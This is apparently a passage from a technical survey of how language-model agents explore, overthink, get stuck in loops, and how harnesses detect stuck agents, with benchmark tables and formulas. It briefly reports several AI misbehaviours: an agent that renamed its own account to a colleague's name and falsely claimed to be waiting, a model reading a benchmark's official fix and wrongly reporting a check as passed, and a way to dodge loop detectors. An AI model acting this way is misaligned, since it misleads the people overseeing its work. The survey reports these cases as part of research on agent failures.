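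In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 variables to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of the conditions are copies of a single condition on four variables that appear in no other condition. The model gets no credit for setting three of the four correctly, so it has to keep trying different combinations. A random guess gets all four right one time in 16. The simple program begins with random guesses for half its queries, and 24 random guesses would succeed at least once about 79% of the time.

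The table gives average scores with 48 queries, over at least 40 runs for each model and task.

| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
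| GPT-5 nano, medium reasoning | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, short reasoning | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |

None of the models beat the simple program on any task, and more reasoning didn't consistently help. But GPT-5 ran only at its minimal reasoning setting, and Qwen3-8B's reasoning was limited to 2,048 tokens, so the table doesn't show how well reasoning models explore when they can think at length.

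In one failed HillSearch run, the small model Qwen2.5-7B explored for its first six queries and spent the other 42 near low hills. In TreeSearch, it tended to follow any branch it entered to the end, even when the rewards were poor. Extra queries also helped the models less than they helped the programs.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the same researchers designed the traps and the programs that avoid them. Someone who didn't know about the narrow peak might reasonably spend more queries near a hill. A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself.

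JafariRaviz and colleagues divided the 48 queries among four runs of 12 and kept the best result. GPT-5's score in TreeSearch rose from 0.63 to 0.94, and GPT-5 nano's score in HillSearch rose from 0.31 to 0.74, even though an ideal single run could make the same 48 queries and do at least as well. A new run doesn't inherit the previous run's commitment to a particular hill or branch. Splitting didn't help every model on every task. GPT-5's score in MaxSatSearch, for example, fell from 0.78 to 0.76.

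The researchers explain when splitting pays off with a simple model of the chance of success, where x is the share of the budget that a run receives:

q(x) = c × x^α, with α between 0 and 1

Because α is below 1, doubling the budget less than doubles the chance of success. Splitting a budget into p equal runs helps if:

1 − (1 − q(x/p))ᵖ > q(x)

Suppose c is 0.3 and α is 0.5. One full run then succeeds 30% of the time. A run with a quarter of the budget succeeds only 15% of the time, but at least one of four such runs succeeds 48% of the time. If c is 0.95 instead, the full run succeeds 95% of the time, and at least one of the four short runs succeeds 92% of the time. So splitting the budget helps agents that usually get stuck and slightly hurts those that usually don't.

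Six summaries per run also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score in HillSearch from 0.33 to 0.62. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that summaries make agents loop more, but the HillSearch summaries kept every point the model had queried, sorted the points, and showed the gaps between them. They also prompted the model to check whether it was stuck near a low hill.

### Failing to look and failing to use

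A low score doesn't show whether an agent failed to look for something or failed to use what it had found. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates these failures by testing agents on a grid. The agent moves one cell at a time and discovers what a cell contains only by entering it. Some cells contain parts of a task, and the agent has to complete some parts before others. The parts have meaningless labels, so it can't guess the order from general knowledge.

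At each moment, the researchers work out which destinations would be useful. These are parts that the agent knows are ready to complete and cells that it has passed but not entered. Once the final part is ready, it is the only useful destination. A move is an error if it doesn't bring the agent closer to any useful destination.

This rule alone would let an agent pace up and down between two destinations, since every step brings it closer to one of them. The researchers therefore also calculate a stale score from the agent's moves since it last made progress:

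S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of closed loops through known cells, e is the number of crossings between the same two cells after the second crossing, and n is the number of visits to the same cell after the second visit. When there are several useful destinations, a move that raises S is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them. An agent that paces between two cells makes its first such error on the third crossing. An error counts against exploration if the agent needed to explore, against exploitation if it needed to use what it knew, and against both if either would have helped.

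Across 13 models, exploration errors predicted success very well and exploitation errors hardly at all. A straight-line fit to the logarithm of exploration errors accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success (R² = 0.947), compared with 0.6% for exploitation errors (R² = 0.006). This is partly due to the task, since an agent can't complete a goal it hasn't found.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved every task, so by April 2026 this test was no longer hard for the strongest models. But in the second half of a run, Gemini often went through new cells on its way to a known destination, while Claude tended to go back through known cells even when a route through new ones was equally short.

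Poor record-keeping partly caused the weaker models' poor exploration. When the harness gave GPT-4.1 an organised record of what it had discovered, its success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. Instructing GPT-4.1 in a single sentence to prioritise exploration also raised its success rate.

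General knowledge can help or mislead an agent deciding where to look. When Park and colleagues replaced the meaningless labels with the steps of cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45% and it made fewer exploration errors, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25% and made more. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) had reported a similar benefit in models available early that year. The models were good at suggesting which options to try when there were many with meaningful descriptions, but they were worse than a simple linear regression at using past results to choose the best one.

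### When nobody explains the rules

Exploration matters even more when the agent has to discover how its environment works. In Xu, Yan and colleagues' *ODYSSEYARENA* (2026), agents face four environments with hidden rules. In one, the agent has to turn on a set of lights, but pressing one switch may affect several of them. In another, it trades stocks whose prices depend on hidden factors. In the other two, it runs a power grid whose wind and solar output varies in hidden cycles, and repairs a software project whose packages conflict with each other. The agent gets up to 200 steps for the lights and 120 for each of the other tasks.

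| Player | Lights | Trading profit | Power grid | Software project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 81.7% | 92.6% | 25.0% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.2% | 67.7% | 30.0% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 28.3% | 17.3% | 23.3% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.3% | 8.6% | 0% | 48.3% |

These are averages over four attempts per task. Humans did better than the models except on the power grid, where Gemini had a slightly higher average. For most models, further steps added little to the success rate after an early period of exploration. When Xu and colleagues gave the models the rules for the lights, the strongest models succeeded almost every time, so their trouble was in discovering the rules.

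The researchers then read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 of them, the agent explored too little, usually by settling on a poor strategy without systematically testing alternatives. In 27, it found useful information but didn't use it later, and in 13 it kept repeating invalid actions despite being told that they had failed. A run could have more than one problem. The harness may have contributed to the agent's failure to use what it had found, because it kept the agent's actions and results but deleted its earlier reasoning.

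When an agent settles early on a poor strategy, Xu and colleagues call it an exploration problem, while Wang and colleagues call it a planning problem. So the finding that only 2 of the 47 runs failed because the agent couldn't form a plan doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' view that planning is the main problem. The two studies also differ in what the agent knows. Lookahead works when the agent can predict what its actions will do, but in the four environments with hidden rules, it has to find this out first.

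Results on AutumnBench point to a similar weakness in older models. The benchmark tests whether an agent can learn how an environment works well enough to handle tasks it didn't know about in advance. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had trouble deciding when and how to revise what they had learned, and more computing power helped only in some cases. The benchmark's researchers reportedly concluded that language models will be fundamentally unable to do this without better ways of designing experiments and updating beliefs, which is a strong claim to base on three models released in 2025.

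An agent can also try many things without exploring much. *OPINE-World* (2026) includes the notes of an agent playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. The agent believed that it had to attach comb-shaped pieces to a yellow object. At step 928, it noted that it had built exactly this arrangement, had received no reward, and had therefore disproved the idea. By step 972, it had attached the combs again. It had tried many arrangements of the same pieces but no new kind of interaction. The paper's remedy is to direct the agent towards the interactions it understands least. This helped in some cases but wasted steps in others.

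### Exploring the wrong amount

Newer agents still differ widely in how well they search. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), six web agents had to find a target among similar-looking items. As the number of distracting items grew, the computer-use agents from Anthropic and OpenAI lost about 10% of their original success rate, while the other four lost 26% to 49%.

*You Know What I Mean* (2026) tested whether agents can find the item a person refers to in a conversation. In 70 to 92% of their failures, the stronger models never came across the right item. When they did, they chose it 87 to 91% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash searched more broadly than Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and was slightly more accurate, but made more tool calls.

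An agent can explore too much, because it also has to check whether a good result was luck. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models a limited number of simulated laboratory measurements to find the best candidate. Because the measurements were noisy, the models had to choose between testing a new candidate and retesting a promising one. Three models used most of their measurements on retests. One made the opposite mistake and trusted single readings, as most models did when Everitt and colleagues asked them to measure blocks. On the artificial version of the task, every model ended up with a worse candidate than a basic scripted strategy did.

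The models that repeated too many tests seem to have run out of new candidates they considered worth trying. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of untested candidates, the models repeated fewer tests, and two of them chose much better candidates on real protein data.

Training may be one reason why agents explore too little. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in text environments without a task and measured what share of a set of checkpoints they discovered. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% on average, but only 18.8% after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing tasks. A model trained this way may learn to go directly to whatever usually earned the reward, which helps on familiar tasks but leaves it with less information on new ones.

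## When an agent thinks instead of testing

Agents can also miss information because they predict what an action would do instead of trying it. Good predictions save steps, and FLARE simulates paths before the agent moves. But predictions will be wrong if they rest on wrong beliefs about the environment, and more thinking can't correct those beliefs when only an observation would show the error.

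An agent's step usually consists of a thought and then an action, but *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) treats the thought as optional. Let xₜ be the context before turn t and π the model's policy. The agent can sample a thought rₜ and then an action aₜ:

rₜ ~ π(· | xₜ), then aₜ ~ π(· | xₜ, rₜ)

Or it can act directly:

aₜ ~ π(· | xₜ)

An agent should think when that will lead to a better action, and act when the result will give it information it couldn't have worked out. A test often takes seconds and changes nothing, so the agent loses little by running it early. It can't undo deleting a database, so it should think before doing that.

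### Testing a fix in thought

Suppose a program on a new server can't connect to its database. The agent assumes the database accepts connections on port 5432, as it did on the old server, but the new database uses port 5433.

The program's settings list port 5432, so the agent concludes that the port is right and the password must be wrong. It imagines running the program with a new password: the program connects on port 5432 and the database accepts the password. Then it considers the firewall and imagines opening port 5432, which also works. Both imagined runs succeed because the agent makes up the database's replies from the same wrong assumption about the port. A single command that lists the server's open ports would expose the mistake.

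If the agent starts out 90% sure of the port, the odds are 9 to 1. Imagined runs, like an agent's own notes, aren't new evidence, so the odds should stay at 9 to 1. Suppose that if the database used port 5432, the real list would include it 99% of the time. Not seeing it multiplies the odds by 0.01, which leaves the agent about 8% sure.

### Measuring overthinking

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) call this choice the reasoning-action dilemma. They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use essential feedback. They used the OpenHands harness to run 19 models, the newest from early 2025, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. This produced about 4,000 trajectories (4,018 in the abstract, 3,908 in the results).

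"The Danger of Overthinking" describes three patterns. In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning and does little. One agent, asked to add an option for skipping checks, wrote a 20-step plan, said the plan would ensure a robust implementation, and stopped. In rogue actions, the agent issues several actions at once, assuming at each step that the previous one worked. In premature disengagement, the agent ends the task without checking the environment, either because it is confident in its solution or because it thinks it can't find one. One agent gave up as soon as it hit an error.

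Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each trajectory and scored it from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 3 means the agent kept interacting with its environment, and 8 to 10 means it relied completely on its own reasoning. The researchers didn't tell the judge whether the agent had resolved the issue. They say they also kept the word "overthinking" out of the prompt to avoid biasing the judge, but the prompt asks for an "overthinking_score".

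The full prompt, in the appendix to *The Danger of Overthinking*, instructs the judge to give a 0 to an agent that applies the same failed fix three times, because the agent waits for feedback each time. The score is meant to measure a different way of getting stuck, so an agent could loop for a whole run and still get the best possible score.

To check the judge, four experts scored 20 trajectories by hand. Across four models, the judge's average scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the experts' averages. This is a weak check, because with only four models, a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six. The scores also differed in size, with averages between 3 and 9 for the experts and between 0 and 4 for the judge.

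### Reasoning models and other models

Cuadron and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models' average scores and success rates, separately for reasoning models and other models.

| | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Average overthinking score | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Change in success rate per extra point of score | −7.9 percentage points | −15.9 percentage points |
| Share of variation the line accounts for (R²) | 0.89 | 0.84 |

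The steeper line for models without reasoning training doesn't show that a given amount of overthinking harms them more. Their overthinking scores varied much less than those of reasoning models (±0.75, compared with ±1.77), so if success varied about equally in both groups, their line would have to be steeper. This is a simpler possible explanation than the paper's suggestion that these models haven't learned to handle long chains of reasoning.

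Reasoning models' average overthinking score was about 1.6 times that of non-reasoning models, although the paper's text gives the ratio as nearly three. But DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, and QwQ-32B scored 2.28, while the related Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.31. Smaller models tended to overthink more in both groups.

The models compared also differed in native function calling, the ability to request tools in a structured format instead of describing the call in ordinary text. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had it, while most of the reasoning models did not. Turning it on for o1 at high reasoning effort reduced the overthinking score from 2.43 to 1.05, below the average for non-reasoning models, and raised the success rate from 29.1% to 47.7%. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that function calling explains the whole improvement, because it raised o1's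 score on a separate multi-turn benchmark only from 36% to 41%.

### Choosing the run with the lowest score

In the paper's best-known result, choosing runs with low overthinking scores improves performance by almost 30% and reduces costs by 43%, though the two figures have different baselines.

| Configuration | Issues resolved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| o1, low effort, one run | 21.0% | $400 |
| o1, low effort, best-scored of two runs | 27.3% | $800 |
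| o1, low effort, best-scored of three runs | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| o1, high effort, one run | 29.1% | $1,400 |

Two low-effort runs resolve almost 30% more issues than one, at twice the cost. They cost 43% less than one high-effort run but resolve slightly fewer issues. Three low-effort runs cost about 14% less than one high-effort run and raise the share of issues resolved by about one percentage point.

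The overthinking score is still useful for choosing between runs. At least one of two low-effort runs succeeded on 32.0% of the issues, so choosing perfectly between them would have gained 11 points over a single run, while using the score gained about six.

### Whether overthinking causes failure

Hard tasks may make an agent both think longer and fail. Comparing two runs by the same model on the same issue controls for difficulty, so the selection result is better evidence than the fitted lines. But part of the link between the score and failure in that result comes from the scoring rules. The judge's input includes the error messages but not the final result, and the judge gives a 10 to an agent that finishes without applying a fix, which is bound to fail.

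Another problem with the fitted lines is that they compare different models. A model that understands code better will resolve more issues and have less reason to give up early. The models also did not all attempt every issue, since 19 models on 500 issues would have produced 9,500 trajectories, more than the study collected.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) shows that such comparisons are a poor guide to causes, because the correlation between run length and failure can reverse depending on which runs are compared. The study analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when different agents were compared on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed ones. Every agent took more steps on harder tasks, which explains at least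 part of the first result. The second comparison controls for difficulty but not for the agent's ability, so it doesn't prove that extra steps help. Both comparisons also measure run length, which isn't the same as overthinking.

A better test is to change how much a model thinks and keep everything else fixed. Cuadron and colleagues did this with o1. At high effort, o1 wrote more reasoning than at low effort, but it had a lower overthinking score (2.43 versus 2.77) and resolved more issues. In their data, overthinking meant acting without feedback, and thinking for longer seems to have made that less common.

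### More thinking in newer models

Current models usually interleave thinking with tool calls, so they can think again after each result. Deleting some of that thinking shows what it contributes. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a judge remove restatements and padding from Kimi-K3's reasoning at each turn. Kimi then chose its action from what was left.

| What the judge removed | Success on SWE-bench Verified | Success on MCP-Atlas (general tool use) |
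|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Restatements and padding (41% and 46% of the reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All reasoning | 73.0% | 56.0% |

Kimi clearly needed its reasoning, but not the redundant parts. Removing them didn't noticeably raise success, so wordiness probably didn't cause its failures. The experiment can't rule out harm from wrong assumptions, because the judge removed only repetition and filler.

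Keeping old thoughts in the context may hurt an agent, even if thinking at each step helps. Cuadron and colleagues suspected that accumulated reasoning distorts how a model interprets later observations. *SWE-AGILE* (2026) gives this some support. Its agent resolved 15.8% of issues when the harness discarded earlier thoughts and 12.4% when it kept them. With thinking disabled, the agent almost never succeeded and took nearly three times as many steps as it did with only its current thoughts.

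Raising the effort setting usually helps, but the gains eventually stop. Zeng and colleagues found that Kimi-K3's average success across four benchmarks rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort, with no measurable further gain at maximum effort. In *ScrambleToolBench*, where tools change partway through a run, high effort increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's episode completion rate from 10% to 90%. Earlier, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested o4-mini and three Claude models and found no improvement from higher effort in 21 of 36 comparisons. Because ties count as no improvement, this result doesn't establish inverse scaling, in which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer.

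*SWE-Test* (2026) tested whether models could find software vulnerabilities by predicting the inputs that trigger them. It varied thinking and feedback separately, and GLM-5.1 made 60 attempts in each condition.

| Reasoning effort | With feedback from running code | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Medium | 28.3% | 3.3% |
| High | 38.3% | 18.3% |

Low effort with feedback did better than high effort without it, though the gap was only four attempts and could be due to chance. Feedback helped at every effort level, and high effort helped with or without feedback, so an agent with access to both should be able to use them together.

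Higher effort now often comes with more testing. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort settings in eight recent models and found that, on software tasks, all eight spent more steps on verification at their highest setting than at their lowest. But in one benchmark, part of the benefit of higher effort came from reading the official fix in the project's history, which GPT-5.6 Sol did on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at its highest setting. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

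Training can also encourage testing. Cuadron and colleagues speculated that DeepSeek-R1 avoided overthinking partly because it had little reinforcement learning on software tasks. But in *SWE-Master* (2026), reinforcement learning on such tasks made a model run commands and edit code more often, and use more of its allowed turns. The difference may come from what the training rewards, since a model rewarded for fixing real code can learn that running it helps.

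### When more thinking replaces looking

The older pattern hasn't disappeared. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes tasks in which a good teammate would notice a problem in a shared workspace that nobody is responsible for. At high effort, Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote 26% more text than at its default setting but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89. Its success rate on these tasks fell from 52% to 27%. It concentrated on its assigned work and read less of the workspace, so it was less likely to find the problem. Across all the tasks, Kimi was the only one of the six models that didn't improve at high effort.

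The effect of thinking can also depend on the kind of action. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) found that thinking before each action in physical tasks made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 better at perception and planning but worse at precise actions such as alignment and navigation.

Some agents have the opposite fault and act when they should leave things alone. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on reports of bugs that needed no fix. The model left the code unchanged 61.5% of the time at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect, which suggests that the model needed an explicit instruction that it could leave the code unchanged.

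Telling agents to write more tests doesn't reliably help either. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for only 2.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified but resolved 359 of the 500. When prompted to write them, it did so for nearly every issue and again resolved 359, with 27 newly resolved issues offsetting 27 it no longer resolved. The counts of new test files exclude existing tests and quick command-line checks, so GPT-5.2 may have been getting feedback all along.

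An agent can also repeat its mistake in the tests it writes. In one task that Sun and colleagues describe, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort checked its output and reported that it met a numerical requirement. The output failed the benchmark's own check, which the low-effort run passed. If the agent with the database problem wrote a test that started a test database on port 5432, the test would pass, but the program still wouldn't connect to the real database.

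## How stuck agents are detected

An agent can repeat its mistakes when it checks its own work, so many harnesses run a separate detector to tell whether it is stuck. The detectors that use the least compute only count steps. Others compare the agent's recent actions, their results or the state of the task, and those that use the most compute have a model read the trajectory and judge whether the agent is stuck.

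### Counting steps and repeated calls

A step limit ends the run when the step count reaches a maximum, such as 50, regardless of what the agent is doing. It eventually stops any stuck agent, though often late, but it also stops agents that are doing well on a long task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative trace of a web agent that needs the total of a cancelled order. At step 32 the agent reads the total, $365.42, and writes that it will report it after visiting the video games category. It never reports the total, and the run ends at the 60-step limit.

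The developers of a coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) found step limits too coarse to catch an agent that kept trying to read a file that didn't exist. They added a check on the tool calls themselves. The harness turns each tool name and its arguments into a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same text, and compares the codes of the 20 most recent calls. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the general rule. There is a loop at step t if:

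hash(aᵢ) = hash(aⱼ) for some i < j ≤ t with j − i ≤ W

Here aᵢ is the tool call at step i, and W is the window, the maximum number of steps between two identical calls that still count as a repeat. For example, the rule flags an agent that runs the same search at steps 4 and 9 if W is at least 5. This version flags the first repeat, while the coding agent's detector allows up to three repetitions.

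Some harnesses count only identical calls made in a row. The one in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sends the agent a reminder after five. Reading a long file page by page doesn't trigger the reminder, because each call has different arguments. But an agent that alternates between two useless calls never triggers it either.

OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection*, a feature for developers who access models through OpenRouter, handles this case better because calls to other tools don't reset its count of repeated calls. It also counts a repeat only if the model has seen the earlier result, so five identical calls sent at once count as one. According to its documentation, an agent can avoid detection by putting a new timestamp in every call, unless the developer specifies which arguments to compare.

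All these rules ignore what the call returned, which can make their results hard to interpret. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted runs in which an agent made the same call for three or more turns in a row, and found them in 12.4% of one model's samples and 28.9% of another's. It concludes that such an agent can't process feedback. But in its example, the agent types "HEAD NORTH" three times, which would be three different moves if each command takes it one place further north.

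The same study also looks for repetition in the agent's thoughts. It flags two consecutive thoughts if their Jaccard similarity is above 75%. This is the number of words the two texts share, divided by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two thoughts each contain 20 distinct words and share 18 of them, their similarity is 18/22, or 82%, and they count as stagnant. Like the 30-gram rule for chains of thought, this method compares wording, so it misses an agent that rephrases the same idea, and it flags two thoughts that differ only in a crucial number.

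### Comparing results and the state of the task

The exact-repeat rule of Chen and colleagues compares results as well as calls, which removes some false alarms. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* is similar but requires more repeats. It checks everything since the user's last message for five patterns.

| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action returns the same observation | 4 times |
| The same action returns an error | 3 times |
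| The agent sends messages without user input or progress | 3 in a row |
| Two action–observation pairs alternate | 6 cycles |
| The context window causes errors | Repeatedly |

The detector is on by default and can stop the run. It ignores superficial differences such as event timestamps, but it compares both each action and the thought that came with it. If an agent writes "let me check again" before one call and "let me check once more" before an identical one, the two may count as different actions. A model that varies its wording could therefore loop for a long time without triggering the detector.

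An action can also be worth repeating when something else has changed, such as trying a locked door again after finding the key. LoopRoute, the system in *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), therefore counts how often the agent has taken an action in a particular state. It identifies the state by details such as the agent's location, its inventory and the actions available to it. When the same pair of state and action recurs too often, LoopRoute calls a language model for up to two actions. It leaves the step number and the growing history out of the state because they change at every step and would make every state look new. The method can compare only what it observes, so it mistakes a second press of a switch for a repeat if the first press changed something hidden.

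Agents that operate a screen have no such tidy list of facts, so *VLAA-GUI* (2026) compares what is on the screen:

nᵃ = |{i ∈ [t−1, t] : aᵢ = aₜ and oᵢ₊₁ ≈ oᵢ}|

nᵒ = |{i ∈ [t−2, t] : oᵢ ≈ oₜ}|

The first number, nᵃ, is how many times in the last two steps the agent took its current action without any visible effect. The second, nᵒ, is how many of the last three screens, including the current one, look like the current one. An agent that clicks a dead button twice gets nᵃ = 2. An agent that opens a menu and closes it again gets nᵒ = 2, even though each click changed the screen.

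In programming, a harness can treat edits as a sign of progress. The detector in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) looks for an agent that repeats a failing command or rereads the same material without editing anything. It uses facts from the execution record and never calls a model, so it uses no tokens and always gives the same result for the same record. But edits are only a rough sign of progress, since an agent can make repeated useless edits.

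### One trace under three rules

Suppose an agent is moving a program to a new server. It starts copying the program's data, waits for the copy to finish, and then looks for the old configuration file. The table shows the results of applying three rules to this invented trace, assuming that they record flags without interfering. Roitman's rule uses a window of 20. OpenHands' rule flags four identical pairs, and we assume that the agent writes the same thought before each check. The third rule is a simple progress check, which flags four steps in a row that leave the server's files unchanged.

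| Step | Action | Result | Repeated call | Four identical pairs | No change in files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start copying the data | Copy started | – | – | – |
| 2 | Check the copy | Still running | – | – | – |
| 3 | Check the copy | Still running | Flag | – | – |
| 4 | Check the copy | Still running | Flag | – | – |
| 5 | Check the copy | Still running | Flag | Flag | – |
| 6 | Check the copy | Finished. This version keeps its settings in the database and has no configuration file | Flag | – | – |
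| 7 | Search the system folder for the configuration file | No match | – | – | – |
| 8 | Search the home folder | No match | – | – | – |
| 9 | Search the backups | No match | – | – | – |
| 10 | Search the whole disk for an older file name | No match | – | – | Flag |

In steps 2 to 6 the agent is legitimately polling a running job, so the flags there are false alarms. If the harness acted on them by blocking repeated calls from step 3, the agent would never get the result showing that the copy had finished. OpenHands' rule would stop the run one step too early. OpenRouter's documentation suggests an exception for tools whose repeated calls are harmless.

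The agent is fixated from step 7 onwards. It has just read that the file doesn't exist, but still searches for it in four places. The rules that detect repetition miss this because every action is different.

The progress check gets both parts right, because the copy keeps writing files while the agent waits and the searches write nothing. But it would also have flagged four useful steps that the agent spent reading logs and source code, since reading doesn't change any files. It would also have raised a false alarm if the agent had been waiting for a long calculation that saved its results only at the end.

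An agent can also be stuck while waiting. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A detector that exempts waiting would miss this. It would have to check who received the message to see that no reply was coming.

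### Judges and probes

A model that reads the trajectory can take such things into account. This takes much more compute than comparing hashes, so some harnesses use a simple rule to decide when to call the model. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, flags an action that would be the third of its kind within a short window. It deliberately matches actions loosely, so two clicks count as the same if they land close together, and any scroll counts as a repeat of any other. Scrolling through a long page will trigger the flag, so a model then has to confirm that the action would continue a loop without progress. If the same model proposes the action and checks for the loop, it may make the same mistake twice, as Gemini's critic did in Pokémon.

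VLAA-GUI uses an external model as a judge to detect patterns that its two counts can't. The judge reads the recent trajectory and returns either "keep" or "switch".

Other judges give more detail. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) gives its judge the whole trajectory and has it report whether the agent got stuck, at which steps, why, and how badly. One criterion is a failure to make "meaningful progress for several steps". The judge decides what is meaningful, so one judge might accept the five checks on the copy and another might not. The prompt also tells the judge to describe an agent that isn't stuck as having completed its task successfully, so the judge can't correctly report an agent that gives up at the first error, which is neither stuck nor successful.

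The wording of the judge's instructions matters a great deal, as it did in the prompt for the overthinking score. A long trajectory also gives the judge a lot to read, and a judge given the full trajectory has information about how the run ended that the agent lacked during the run.

A probe would instead use the model's hidden states at each step to estimate the probability that the agent is stuck. This might give an earlier warning than the text does, since Duan and colleagues found that internal states can start to cycle before the wording repeats. But the developer needs access to the model's internals and a large set of steps labelled as stuck or not, and the probe would learn any mistakes in those labels. The probes of GPT-OSS-20B decode a map of the grid, which is useful for finding false beliefs but doesn't indicate when the agent should change course.

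### Finding endless loops in the code

Developers can look for some problems before an agent runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches the code of agents for "infinite agentic loops", in which a program can keep calling models or tools with no effective limit. One example, from a project called bisheng, sends a request to a model and repeats for as long as the model asks for another tool call, so only the model's output can end the loop. Each round adds the web search request to the message history, which makes the next call longer and more expensive.

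IAL-Scan, released in July 2026, is a static analyser, a tool that reads code without running it. It first extracts the loops, model calls, tool calls, growing histories and limits. Agent frameworks often hide loops behind settings, so IAL-Scan also includes a description of how eight common frameworks connect these parts. It then builds a graph of which steps can lead to which others and finds the groups of steps where execution can return to its starting point.

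For each group, it checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle, since a nearby limit may not stop it. For example, capping an inner agent at ten turns doesn't stop an outer loop from repeatedly restarting that agent.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent repositories from GitHub. It found 340 candidates, and 74 remained after GPT-5.5 helped discard the weaker ones. The researchers reviewed these manually and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. In the six false alarms, there was a limit, but it was somewhere hard to recognise, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

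Precision doesn't measure how many loops the tool missed. To estimate that number, the researchers gave the 264 projects with candidates to Codex and to GPT-5.5 without a coding agent, then checked the additional loops these reported and confirmed seven that IAL-Scan had missed. There may well be more, because Codex timed out or hit an error on 75 of the projects and GPT-5.5 alone read only part of the code. Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed failures, but that comparison favours IAL-Scan because it had found all 68.

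Using a model as a filter also makes the results less stable. The static analysis returned the same 340 candidates every time, but the filter kept 68, 64 and 60 of the real failures over three runs. With GPT-5.4 mini as the filter, it kept only 41.

A confirmed failure here means that the code has no reliable limit, though the agent may never have looped in practice. An agent can also get stuck and still pass the scan, because Hou and colleagues exclude agents that make no progress for reasons the code doesn't reveal. For example, an agent with a limit of 50 steps passes even if it spends all 50 looking for a file that doesn't exist. IAL-Scan is best seen as a check that the step limit, the crudest detector, is in place and covers the right loop.

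### Diagnosing failed runs

After a run has failed, there is time to ask what went wrong. HORIZON, the benchmark that Wang, Bai and colleagues published in April 2026, uses a model to assign failures to seven categories, including planning errors, false assumptions and forgotten constraints. To check the categories, two experts labelled 40 failed trajectories, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

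κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two experts reached 0.61, while the judge and one expert reached 0.84, also on 40 trajectories. This doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a second expert, because the comparison uses one person's labels on a small set. The researchers also calibrated the judge as part of the process, so its labels may match that person's labeling habits.

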